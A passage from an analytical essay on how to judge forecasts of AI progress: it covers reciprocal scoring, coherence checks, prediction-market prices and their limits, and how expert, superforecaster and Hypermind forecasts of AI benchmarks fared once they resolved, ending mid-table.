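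Reciprocal scoring has a similar problem. A specialist who knows that 50% is right but that everyone else will say 70% gets the best score by answering 70%, so the reader never sees the correct number. The method assumes that the most reliable way to predict other careful forecasters is to work out the truth. This is plausible if they are skilled, can't coordinate and have no obvious round number to settle on. But two groups that each expect the other to say 50% could both get perfect scores without thinking about the question.

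A proxy group from another field would expose a bias that only the specialists have. It would also penalise the specialists for knowing anything the other group doesn't, and that knowledge is the main reason to consult them. A panel that copied the proxy would get a perfect score, so these methods can't show that a panel adds information beyond the proxy's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a trial of this idea in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and the institute called their success at this *intersubjective accuracy*. Participants who did this better gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and human extinction from every source. They may have been better forecasters in general, in which case their lower estimates deserve more trust, but they may also have predicted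 other participants well because they shared the same assumptions. The institute planned to find out which by comparing participants' intersubjective accuracy with their accuracy on forecasts that resolve later.

### A vote share that looked like a probability

Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misread, even for the people who ask for them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The organisers couldn't expect any scenario to match reality exactly, so they asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

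According to the first report, experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In November 2025, a reader on an online forum objected that a scenario can be the closest match without coming true in full. The reader's more serious objection was that the experts had predicted a share of votes, which isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Likewise, an expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario should answer 30%, however sure they are of that figure.

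The institute accepted both points and changed the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

The original figure can't be converted into a probability afterwards, because panelists with different beliefs about rapid progress could have given the same answer. One panelist might think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Another might be certain that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first gives rapid progress a 23% chance and the second may think it won't happen. The first might even answer 0%, because the most likely result is that nobody chooses the scenario. Asking for the probability that *most* panelists will choose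 the rapid scenario would have come closer to what readers wanted to know.

When the panel votes, the organisers can score these answers as forecasts of a vote share. This is a better test than comparing today's forecasts with each other, because the voters will have seen five more years of evidence. But the panel will still be judging its own predictions. If its members consistently underrate AI progress, they could correctly predict that most of them will say progress was slow.

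### Checking forecasts for consistency

Some forecasts must be wrong however events turn out. Suppose a specialist gives a 50% chance that the best score on a test will reach 80% this year and a 60% chance that it will reach 90%. These forecasts can't both be right, because any score that reaches 90% also reaches 80%. Changing both to 55% would improve the specialist's total Brier score in every possible case: from 0.61 to 0.605 if the best score reaches neither threshold, from 0.61 to 0.505 if it reaches only the lower one, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it reaches both.

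*Coherence checks* test for contradictions like this one. An organiser can also ask about an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100%, or ask for the chance of reaching a milestone by each of several dates, which should never fall as the date gets later. Hiding the related questions among others makes it harder for specialists to adjust one answer to match another.

Asking the same question in two formats can reveal how much the answers depend on the format. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, asking for the risk of human extinction as odds instead of a percentage produced estimates about a million times lower, according to a reader's comment below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but the survey of the public couldn't test that.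 Until someone tests it, it seems unwise to read much into the difference between a panel forecast of 0.1% and one of 1% on a question like this.

Passing a coherence check is weak evidence of knowledge. Someone who answers 50% to every question about thresholds and dates would pass, and so could a panel whose members all make the same mistake about the pace of progress. The checks are useful mainly for finding people who misunderstood the questions or didn't take them seriously.

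### Judging forecasters by their reasons

Screening tests are meant to predict who will forecast well. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible signs of skill among people who took part in more than one season of the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments. It also introduced a new test, in which a language model read the explanation given with each forecast and scored it for sixty features, such as using past frequencies, relying on gut feeling or oversimplifying. A statistical model combined these into one score, using weights learned from the previous season.

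The table shows how strongly each sign correlated with accuracy over a season. The last column converts the correlation into the chance that, of two forecasters, the one who looks better on that sign is also more accurate. (This assumes that both measures are roughly normally distributed. For the size of updates, smaller is better.)

| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better of two |
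|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.70 | 75% |
| Average size of updates | 0.57 | 69% |
| Language model's score for written reasons | 0.55 | 69% |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.52 | 67% |
| Older text-analysis methods | 0.43 | 64% |
| Length of written reasons | 0.30 | 60% |

Past accuracy was the best guide, but measuring it requires a season of resolved questions. The study's accuracy measure gives more credit to people who answer more questions, so some of that 0.70 may reflect steady participation rather than skill. Updates are visible only if a panel forecasts repeatedly. Written reasons are available on the first day, and scoring all 55,463 explanations in the main sample cost about $400.

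The features that lowered forecasters' combined score included oversimplifying and ignoring comparable past cases. The feature with the largest positive weight was whether the forecast matched the explanation, which is a kind of coherence check. On a set of explanations rated by both people and the language model, the human ratings correlated with forecasters' accuracy at 0.40 and the model's at 0.50. People also tended to rate longer explanations higher (a correlation of 0.62), although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

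Written reasons were better for finding weak forecasters than for finding the best ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasters into nine groups by score, normalised accuracy rose by 0.24 across the lowest three groups, 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the highest three. An organiser with eight specialists could use the test to decide whose forecasts to treat more sceptically, but shouldn't rely on it to pick the best forecaster.

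The test also worked on a separate set of forecasts, with a correlation of 0.46, but its scoring of features was fitted to questions that resolved within weeks or months, mostly about world politics. Karvetski and colleagues note that short screening tests of reasoning ability or personality also predict accuracy, but that using them requires assuming that performance on the test transfers to the forecasts. That assumption is much harder to check for a panel on AI in 2035. Specialists who learn which features earn a high score could also write their explanations to match, without changing how they forecast.

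## Whether a small market's price carries information

An organiser can let the specialists bet instead of asking them for forecasts. In a *prediction market*, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to profit by buying the contract for less than 70 cents or selling it for more. So people tend to read a price of 70 cents as a 70% probability.

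### From price to probability

That reading depends on how much each trader is willing and able to bet. Suppose all the traders have the same small budget and care only about expected profit, so each spends all of it on the side they think is underpriced. At a price of 70 cents, "yes" buyers put up 70 cents of every dollar staked. Because the budgets are equal, 70% of the traders must be buying "yes", which means that 70% think the chance is above 70%. The average belief among all the traders could be as low as 49%, if the buyers are barely above 70% and the others think the event is impossible, or as high as 91%, if the buyers are certain and the others are barely below 70%. The economist Charles Manski published these limits in 2006. A platform that caps everyone's stake creates much the same situation.

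When traders are more cautious, the price is closer to their average belief. If they all bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Fees allow a market's price to differ from what traders believe. If a trade costs 2 cents, someone who believes 70% has no reason to trade at any price between 68 and 72 cents. Having to keep money in a contract for years has a similar but much larger effect.

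A market's price can be useful even if its traders don't resemble the public. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examined trading records from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, for the 2024 elections. It found that 86% of the traders were men and half were under 30. The traders tended to prefer Harris, yet the prices favored Trump, so they didn't simply reflect who the traders wanted to win.

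### Pooling what the traders know

Economists say that a market *aggregates* information when its price reflects the pooled private information of all the traders, which no single trader has. A price that equals the traders' average belief may still leave out most of what they know. The eight specialists' average is 70%, but their separate evidence together justifies 99.9%, so a price of 70 cents would not aggregate their information.

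Nobody can run the test directly outside a laboratory, because nobody knows everything the traders know. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, solved this by giving the traders their information. In each round, one of three states, X, Y or Z, determined what an asset would pay. If the state was X, half the traders learned that it wasn't Y and the other half that it wasn't Z, so identifying the state required combining what the two groups knew.

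In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) explain how the price could reveal an asset's true value. Suppose the asset pays 50, 240 or 490 francs with equal probability, and the true value is 50. Traders who know it isn't 240 value the asset at 270 on average, and those who know it isn't 490 value it at 145. Anyone who knew it wasn't 50 would pay up to 365. When nobody offers more than 270, the traders can infer that nobody has ruled out 50, so the asset must be worth 50.

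Plott and Sunder found that prices approached the fully informed value when a single asset paid every trader the same amount, and when traders could buy a separate contract for each state. Prices didn't aggregate the information when the only asset paid different traders different amounts. Plott and Sunder suspected that traders in those markets couldn't tell whether a high bid came from someone with good information or from someone who would receive a larger payment.

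Corgnet and colleagues repeated the two successful designs with 144 students and four times as much data, and didn't get the same result. In one market, the contract for state X should have cost 230 francs whenever the state was X. In the last such round, it averaged 215 in the original experiment but 98 in the replication. Across all sessions, prices were closer on average to the predictions of a model in which traders learn nothing from one another. In a revised paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, they combined features of the original designs and found robust aggregation, but concluded that it is fragile and happens only in limited circumstances.

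These markets mostly had twelve traders. Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, tested groups of three. In the simple task, the experimenter picked one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that landed heads 40% of the time. Each person privately saw a few flips, and the group had to forecast another flip. In the harder task, the group forecast three related coins at once, which gave eight possible outcomes.

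The groups used four methods. The *double auction* was an ordinary market with bids and offers. The *pari-mutuel* system worked like racetrack betting. With the *market scoring rule*, anyone could change a public forecast, and they gained or lost according to how much the change raised or lowered its log score. In the *iterated poll*, each person gave a forecast, saw the group's average and tried again, for five rounds. Everyone in the poll then received the same payment, based on the log score of the final average.

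The table shows the average distance between each method's forecast and the forecast of someone who had seen every flip. Smaller is better.

| Method | Two outcomes | Eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

The auction and the poll did about equally well on the simple task. On the harder one, the poll was clearly better than the auction (p < 0.001) but not distinguishable from the market scoring rule. With eight outcomes, the auction never beat the forecast justified by the published odds alone, and the poll beat that forecast in only 31% of rounds. The published version of the study, *Prediction Markets* (2010), reports that the poll outperforms the auction when information is complex.

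Healy and colleagues think the auction failed partly because three people couldn't keep track of eight contracts. The chance of three tails was 32% regardless of what anyone had seen, but the auction's prices were further from that figure than the other methods' estimates were. Traders in an auction can also profit by hiding what they know, whereas everyone in the poll earns more if the average is accurate. The participants were students who traded briefly for about $35, so specialists with months to trade might do better. But for eight specialists with several related questions, a poll with feedback looks safer than an auction.

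### Testing prices outside the laboratory

Field tests can't show whether a price contains everything the traders know, but they can show whether it contains something useful.

The most common test is whether prices are calibrated. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 yes/no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Calibration depended on the subject, the time left and how much people had traded, so the same price could imply different probabilities in different markets. Good calibration in a site's election markets therefore doesn't show that the price of an AI-milestone contract with thirty traders on the same site is reliable. There may be too few resolved AI-milestone contracts to check their calibration separately, and even calibrated prices could predict no better than a base rate.

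Another test is whether a simple trading rule would have made money, since a profitable rule shows that the price missed some information. In a *thin market*, one with few traders or little money at stake, the profits may be imaginary. Suppose a contract last traded at 60 cents a week ago, and news has since raised the true chance to 75%. An analyst who assumes a trader could still buy at 60 cents will record an expected profit of 15 cents. But if the cheapest current offer is 78 cents, the real trade loses 3 cents on average.

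A thin market can also pass this test without being accurate. If the best bid is 55 cents and the best offer is 85, no trading rule can make money if the true chance is between them, so the midpoint of 70 could be wrong by up to 15 points. The election models that Sethi and colleagues tested beat the market only on less visible races, as we would expect if prices are less reliable where fewer people pay attention.

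An analyst can also compare the price with a poll or a model, or use Fair and Shiller's regression to test whether the price adds information to either. The Good Judgment Project ran both markets and polls on geopolitical questions. According to figures collected by the research group AI Impacts, the markets' Brier scores were about 20% better than those of ordinary teams, but teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. The regression may reveal little in a thin market. If the few traders all read the same poll before trading, the price will hardly differ from it, and twenty outcomes are too few to show whether the small differences mean anything.

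The last test is whether the price moves before public news. If a laboratory's employees buy a contract on Monday and the laboratory announces a new model on Tuesday, Monday's price contained information that the public lacked. But in a thin market, one careless order can also move the price by 10 points. An analyst who looks only at the days before announcements will sometimes find such a move by luck, so they should also count the large moves that had no news after them. The opposite mistake is to conclude that traders ignored news when nobody traded that day. Even a genuine early move may show only that one person knew something.

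### Betting on whether findings replicate

Markets on scientific replications are a good test of small expert markets because they resolve within a reasonable time and the traders also answered a survey. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 psychology studies that other scientists were repeating. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled these with three later projects, for a total of 103 findings.

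The traders, mostly academics, first gave a probability that each finding would replicate. They then traded for about two weeks with tokens that the organisers later exchanged for money. An automated trader using a market scoring rule always offered to buy or sell. In the table, a forecast is correct if it was on the right side of 50%.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
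|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

Gordon and colleagues report that the overall difference between the market and the survey isn't significant (p = 0.29). But their test treats the two sets of forecasts as if they covered different findings. Their published counts imply that the market and the survey were on different sides of 50% for only 11 findings, and that the market was right about nine of those. Eleven flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 6.5% of the time, so the evidence for the market is stronger than the p-value of 0.29 suggests, but still not conclusive.

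Gordon and colleagues found a significant difference in the average gap between forecast and outcome, which was 0.384 for the market and 0.423 for the survey. But the unsquared gap isn't a proper score, and it tends to favor the market because the market's prices were more extreme than the survey averages. The averages, spreads and correlations they report imply Brier scores of about 0.192 for the market and 0.206 for the survey, a lead of 0.014 for the market. By MacKay's limit, the standard deviation of that lead could be as large as 0.012, so the lead could easily be luck.

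Both methods clearly beat a coin flip, but a forecast based only on the original p-values did about as well. Of the findings whose original p-value was 0.005 or lower, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Someone who predicted that the first group would replicate and the second wouldn't would have been correct on 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the market. The market may still have added information to the p-values, but its success rate alone doesn't show that.

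The traders also shared an optimistic bias that trading didn't remove. The average price was 63 cents, although only 49% of the findings replicated. Subtracting 14 cents from every price would have improved the market's Brier score to about 0.17, but nobody could have known the right correction beforehand.

Later results are less encouraging. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts against 29 new replications. The market's starting prices, based on the original p-values, had an average accuracy of 0.64. After trading, the accuracy was 0.61, the same as the survey's. Marcoci and colleagues also cite a study of 22 tests of whether established theories applied in new settings, in which markets and surveys were both right only half the time. Those questions arguably resemble AI milestones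 more than direct replications do.

It is also unclear how much of the market's small advantage came from trading. Participants answered the survey first, then had two more weeks to think and saw one another's bets before the market ended. A fairer comparison would be a second survey, taken after everyone had seen the averages from the first. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found that experts who discussed their forecasts without trading correctly judged 84% of 25 findings, near the top of the accuracy range for markets on the projects those findings came from.

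### Thin markets and manipulation

A thin market can still be accurate. The replication markets averaged only 76 trades each, and Gordon and colleagues estimate that 90% of the improvement in accuracy came within the first 69. Healy and colleagues found that the number of trades in their double auction didn't predict its accuracy well. Accuracy depends more on whether anyone who knows better has a reason to correct a bad price.

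Suppose an organiser sets up a yes/no market with a market scoring rule that starts the price at 50 cents and can lose the organiser at most $69. Pushing the price to 90 cents costs $161. If the event has a 50% chance, the manipulator gets back $110 on average, for an expected loss of $51. That is a small sum for a company that wants its next product to look certain. Someone who knows the true chance could expect to earn the same $51 by pushing the price back, but a busy specialist might not bother.

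Rothschild and Sethi (2015) point out that even presidential markets were once small enough that manipulating them cost little compared with a national campaign. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) reports that traders wagered close to $3.7 billion on the 2024 presidential election on Polymarket, but it still warns about manipulation. That volume doesn't make a small AI contract on the same platform any harder to manipulate. Anyone who quotes such a contract should also give the best bid and offer and the cost of moving the price by 10 points.

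### AI contracts that pay out years from now

Long waits for a payout distort prices even without manipulation. If a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest, $1 invested elsewhere would grow to $1.22 in five years. A contract with a 70% chance of paying $1 after five years is therefore worth buying only below 58 cents, and betting against the event is worthwhile only if the price is above 75 cents. Between those prices, a trader who cares only about expected profit does better investing elsewhere. The table shows the range of prices at which such a trader won't bet on either side.

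| Trader's belief | One year to wait | Five years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2–6 cents | 2–19 cents |
| 50% | 48–52 cents | 41–59 cents |
| 70% | 67–71 cents | 58–75 cents |
| 98% | 94–98 cents | 81–98 cents |

The distortion is worst for very unlikely and very likely events. A contract on an AI milestone could trade at 15 cents for years even though every trader thinks the milestone has a 2% chance, because betting against it would tie up 85 cents to make 15. Platforms that pay interest on stakes reduce the problem.

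Some AI outcomes would also change what the winnings are worth. Nobody could collect on a contract about human extinction, so its price would be almost useless for estimating the risk. If AI made everyone much richer, an extra dollar would matter less, which would lower the price of a contract on that outcome. A programmer who expects to lose work when AI reaches a milestone might buy a contract on that milestone as insurance, paying more than 70 cents for a 70% chance of receiving $1.

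Past calibration can't yet correct these distortions, because Polymarket opened in 2020 and Kalshi in 2021, and neither has much of a record with five-year contracts. Le's results are a reason not to assume that prices on five-year contracts behave like prices on shorter ones. An organiser can avoid the cost of waiting by also asking the traders for their probabilities, as the replication projects did, though people may take less care when they have no money at stake.

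It seems reasonable to treat the price as a rough probability when an AI question resolves within a few months and has active traders on both sides. A price on a distant question gives only a range of probabilities. If all the traders agree and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a price of 70 cents on a milestone five years away is consistent with any belief from about 64% to 85%, and a price of 12 cents with any belief from 0 to about 15%.

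## AI panels whose forecasts have resolved

Few panels forecast AI milestones early and precisely enough for us to score them today. The fullest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants also forecast climate technology, pandemics and nuclear weapons, so we can check whether their AI forecasts were less accurate than their others.

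### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

About half of the participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on global risks, typically from universities, research laboratories or think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Everyone first forecast alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

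Some of the experts may have known little about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, is quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten as having noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. The experts who finished were also an unusual group. According to readers' comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's first announcement of the results, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

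The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about long-term risks. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Months of argument changed few minds, even though the organisers paid people for being persuasive.

### The first 38 questions

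By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on these questions. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a typical member of the most accurate group would rank at about the 57th percentile of the least accurate group.

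The experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So the participants' knowledge or effort did improve their forecasts, but individually they still did worse than anybody could have done in 2022 either by assuming that nothing would change or by extending the current trend.

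Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which put it ahead of roughly 84% of individuals. Averaging helps any group, so this gain isn't evidence of expertise. The comparison with the baselines is more informative. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend. Blending the median with the trend forecast might still have improved on the trend alone, but a reader choosing a single forecast in 2022 would have had no clear reason to choose the panel's over the trend.

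The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on some AI questions. In mid-2022 the best AI system solved about 50% of MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems. By the start of 2025 the record was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

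The forecasters expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

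The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant. The institute had hoped to learn whose warnings about the distant future deserve more trust. If the people who forecast 2024 best had also given higher (or lower) chances of extinction, a reader would have had some reason to move towards their view.

This is only weak evidence that forecasting skill and beliefs about risk are unrelated. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so it would normally have to measure about 0.15 or more to be significant. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would shrink to about 0.15 in the data, and the institute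 would miss it about half the time.

The resolved questions may also have been the wrong ones to settle the disagreement. The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage one reader quotes from the institute's original report. Two people who give the same forecasts for 2024 will get the same score, whatever they believe about 2100. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. Agreeing on when AI will match human abilities wouldn't remove most of that gap. When a follow-up survey asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, their median rose only to 1%.

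This result bears on the earlier finding that participants who predicted one another's answers well gave lower estimates of every long-term risk. If they were better forecasters in general, we might expect the participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions to have given lower risk estimates too, but so far that isn't the case.

### Four surprises in AI

The experts most clearly outperformed the superforecasters on four AI outcomes. Three were record scores on the language-model tests MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

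| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. The outcomes would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if these percentages were likelihoods and the questions were independent, but both assumptions are doubtful.

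The institute describes the percentages as the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened. This is clear for the Olympiad, where the question was whether AI would win gold by July 2025. But a test score could be anything from 0 to 100%, and 21.4% is too high a probability for one exact score, so the figure is probably the chance of a score *at least as high* as the actual one.

We can check this for MATH. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Under those forecasts, a score in the high 80s would have a 21.4% chance of being equalled or beaten. That is a plausible record for the middle of 2024, but not for the end of the year, when the record was 94.8%. The forecasts gave only about a 5% chance of a score that high.

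If the benchmark percentages are chances of doing at least this well, their ratios exaggerate the evidence for the experts. A likelihood ratio should compare how much probability each group placed on the score that occurred, without counting the higher scores that didn't. Suppose both groups' forecasts were normally distributed and equally wide. The three benchmark ratios then fall to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, and the total falls from 65 to 21. (The experts' MATH and MMLU forecasts were somewhat narrower than the superforecasters', which would push it back up a little.)

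The other assumption, independence, fails more badly. In June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training held the record on MATH. Anyone who underestimated that model would be wrong about both. If all four outcomes were one surprise, the typical ratio of about 3 is a better guide than the product. If the Olympiad counts as a second surprise, because it came later and required full written proofs, the ratio is about 10 to 1.

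The evidence therefore supports odds much closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1. A reader who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have forecast AI better should now be perhaps 75 to 90% confident that the experts did.

The experts' lead on AI may reflect high expectations for the technology they work on rather than an understanding of it. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in hydrogen and carbon capture, where the experts were less accurate. High expectations improve forecasters' scores when a technology does well, which would explain how the experts could do better on AI benchmarks without being more accurate overall.

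It isn't clear that the experts were badly wrong about AI. The probability a calibrated forecaster gives to a result at least as high as the actual one is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. The experts' probabilities averaged 24.6% across four questions. A calibrated forecaster would average that or lower only about 4% of the time if the questions were independent, but about a quarter of the time if all four results came from a single surprise. The superforecasters averaged 9.7%, and an average that low would occur about one time in a thousand with independent questions and one in ten with a single surprise.

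### Hypermind's forecasts, 2021 to 2023

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had begun a similar test a year earlier. In August 2021 he commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to collect forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and their first forecasts were for June 30, 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
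|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress on video was slightly faster than they expected, while progress on altered images was slower. The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per person for each forecast, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, made the same mistake when Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

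The record on MATH was about 7% until Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. Google published that result on June 30, the day the question resolved. If it had published a day later, the question would have resolved at about 7%, and the Hypermind forecasters would have overestimated progress. Their failure to predict the jump would have shown up only in the next year's score.

Forecasters had until the summer of 2022 to predict the scores for June 30, 2023. Hypermind's second MATH forecast was good, with the actual score of 69.6% inside its range. Its MMLU forecast was again too low, with the actual score of 86.4% far outside its range. Steinhardt judged that Metaculus's crowd did best and that he came a close second. His MATH forecast was slightly too high and his MMLU forecast slightly too low. Metaculus expected a little more progress than he did on both. Some forecasters had therefore stopped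 underestimating MATH after one bad surprise.

Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with the tournament's. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he used Metaculus's latest predictions for 2024 in place of actual results. He ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters and both above Hypermind, but stresses that he had only two benchmarks. In the first round, most superforecasters didn't know about the Minerva result, and their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, barely above the existing record. They later raised it. Some may have run out of time, but the low forecast was at least partly due to not knowing about existing results rather than misjudging future progress.

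### The biosecurity panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters about the risk that language models would help people make biological weapons. One question was when AI would match expert virologists. AI systems had already done so by the time the institute published the panel's forecast, which gave a date still in the future.

This was a serious error, but it concerned only one milestone on one test. An AI could match virologists on a test without being able to help a novice make a weapon, so we can't use this error to estimate the size, or even the direction, of any error in forecasts of that ability.

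Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* connects this result with a similar mistake in a larger survey. At the start of 2025, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high that year, and it did. Many forecasters had argued that AI wouldn't invent truly new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was correct. They went wrong by doubting that AI could meaningfully help people with only basic training, which was enough for a high rating.

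### Should readers adjust AI forecasts upwards?

Panels have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so many people conclude that readers should expect faster progress than the next panel predicts. Separately recruited groups, including paid generalists, superforecasters, AI experts and biologists, made the same mistake, which supports this conclusion. One plausible reason for the mistake is that many superforecasters in the tournament dismissed recent AI progress as another round of hype, as McCluskey reports.

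Another reason is that the best-informed people may have to stay silent. One participant in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest said in a comment on Steinhardt's article that he had declined to forecast MMLU because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. If laboratories usually know about progress before anyone else, a panel without their employees will tend to be behind. The tournament's spending forecasts suggest the same. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives median predictions of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts for the cost of training an AI model in 2024. According to a leak cited by Astral Codex Ten, GPT-4 had cost $63 million.

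But these misses overlap, because Hypermind, Samotsvety and the tournament all forecast MATH. The results from Minerva and GPT-4 therefore contradicted several panels' forecasts at once, and three panels that make the same mistake about the same model provide little more evidence than one.

Selective memory also makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel forecasts twenty independent quantities, and a reader remembers only the four where progress exceeded the forecast by most. On average, the panel will have given those four a 12% chance of turning out at least as high as they did. That is about half the experts' 24.6% and slightly above the superforecasters' 9.7%.

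The tournament asked about only three AI benchmarks, so its benchmark results weren't picked this way. The Olympiad result is more suspect because forecasters had to say when AI would win gold, and such a question can resolve early only if the event happens early. Suppose a panel gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving within three years, and one does. One in ten arrived, as the panel forecast, but the only question that has resolved makes the panel look too cautious. An evaluator can avoid this by also scoring the three-year forecasts for the nine milestones that haven't arrived.

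An extreme example is the tournament's unresolved question of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, few people will remember the result, which will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

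Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated AI progress. Besides the altered images in 2022, Open Philanthropy mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. Anyone who corrected for this by predicting slower progress would have made their forecasts less accurate just before the largest surprises.

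Epoch AI's figures allow a more direct test, because its 421 forecasters made their predictions after the early misses were well known. The table shows the effect of assuming 25% more progress on each benchmark than the median forecast implied. RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 1 is the level of human experts.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | With 25% more progress | Result |
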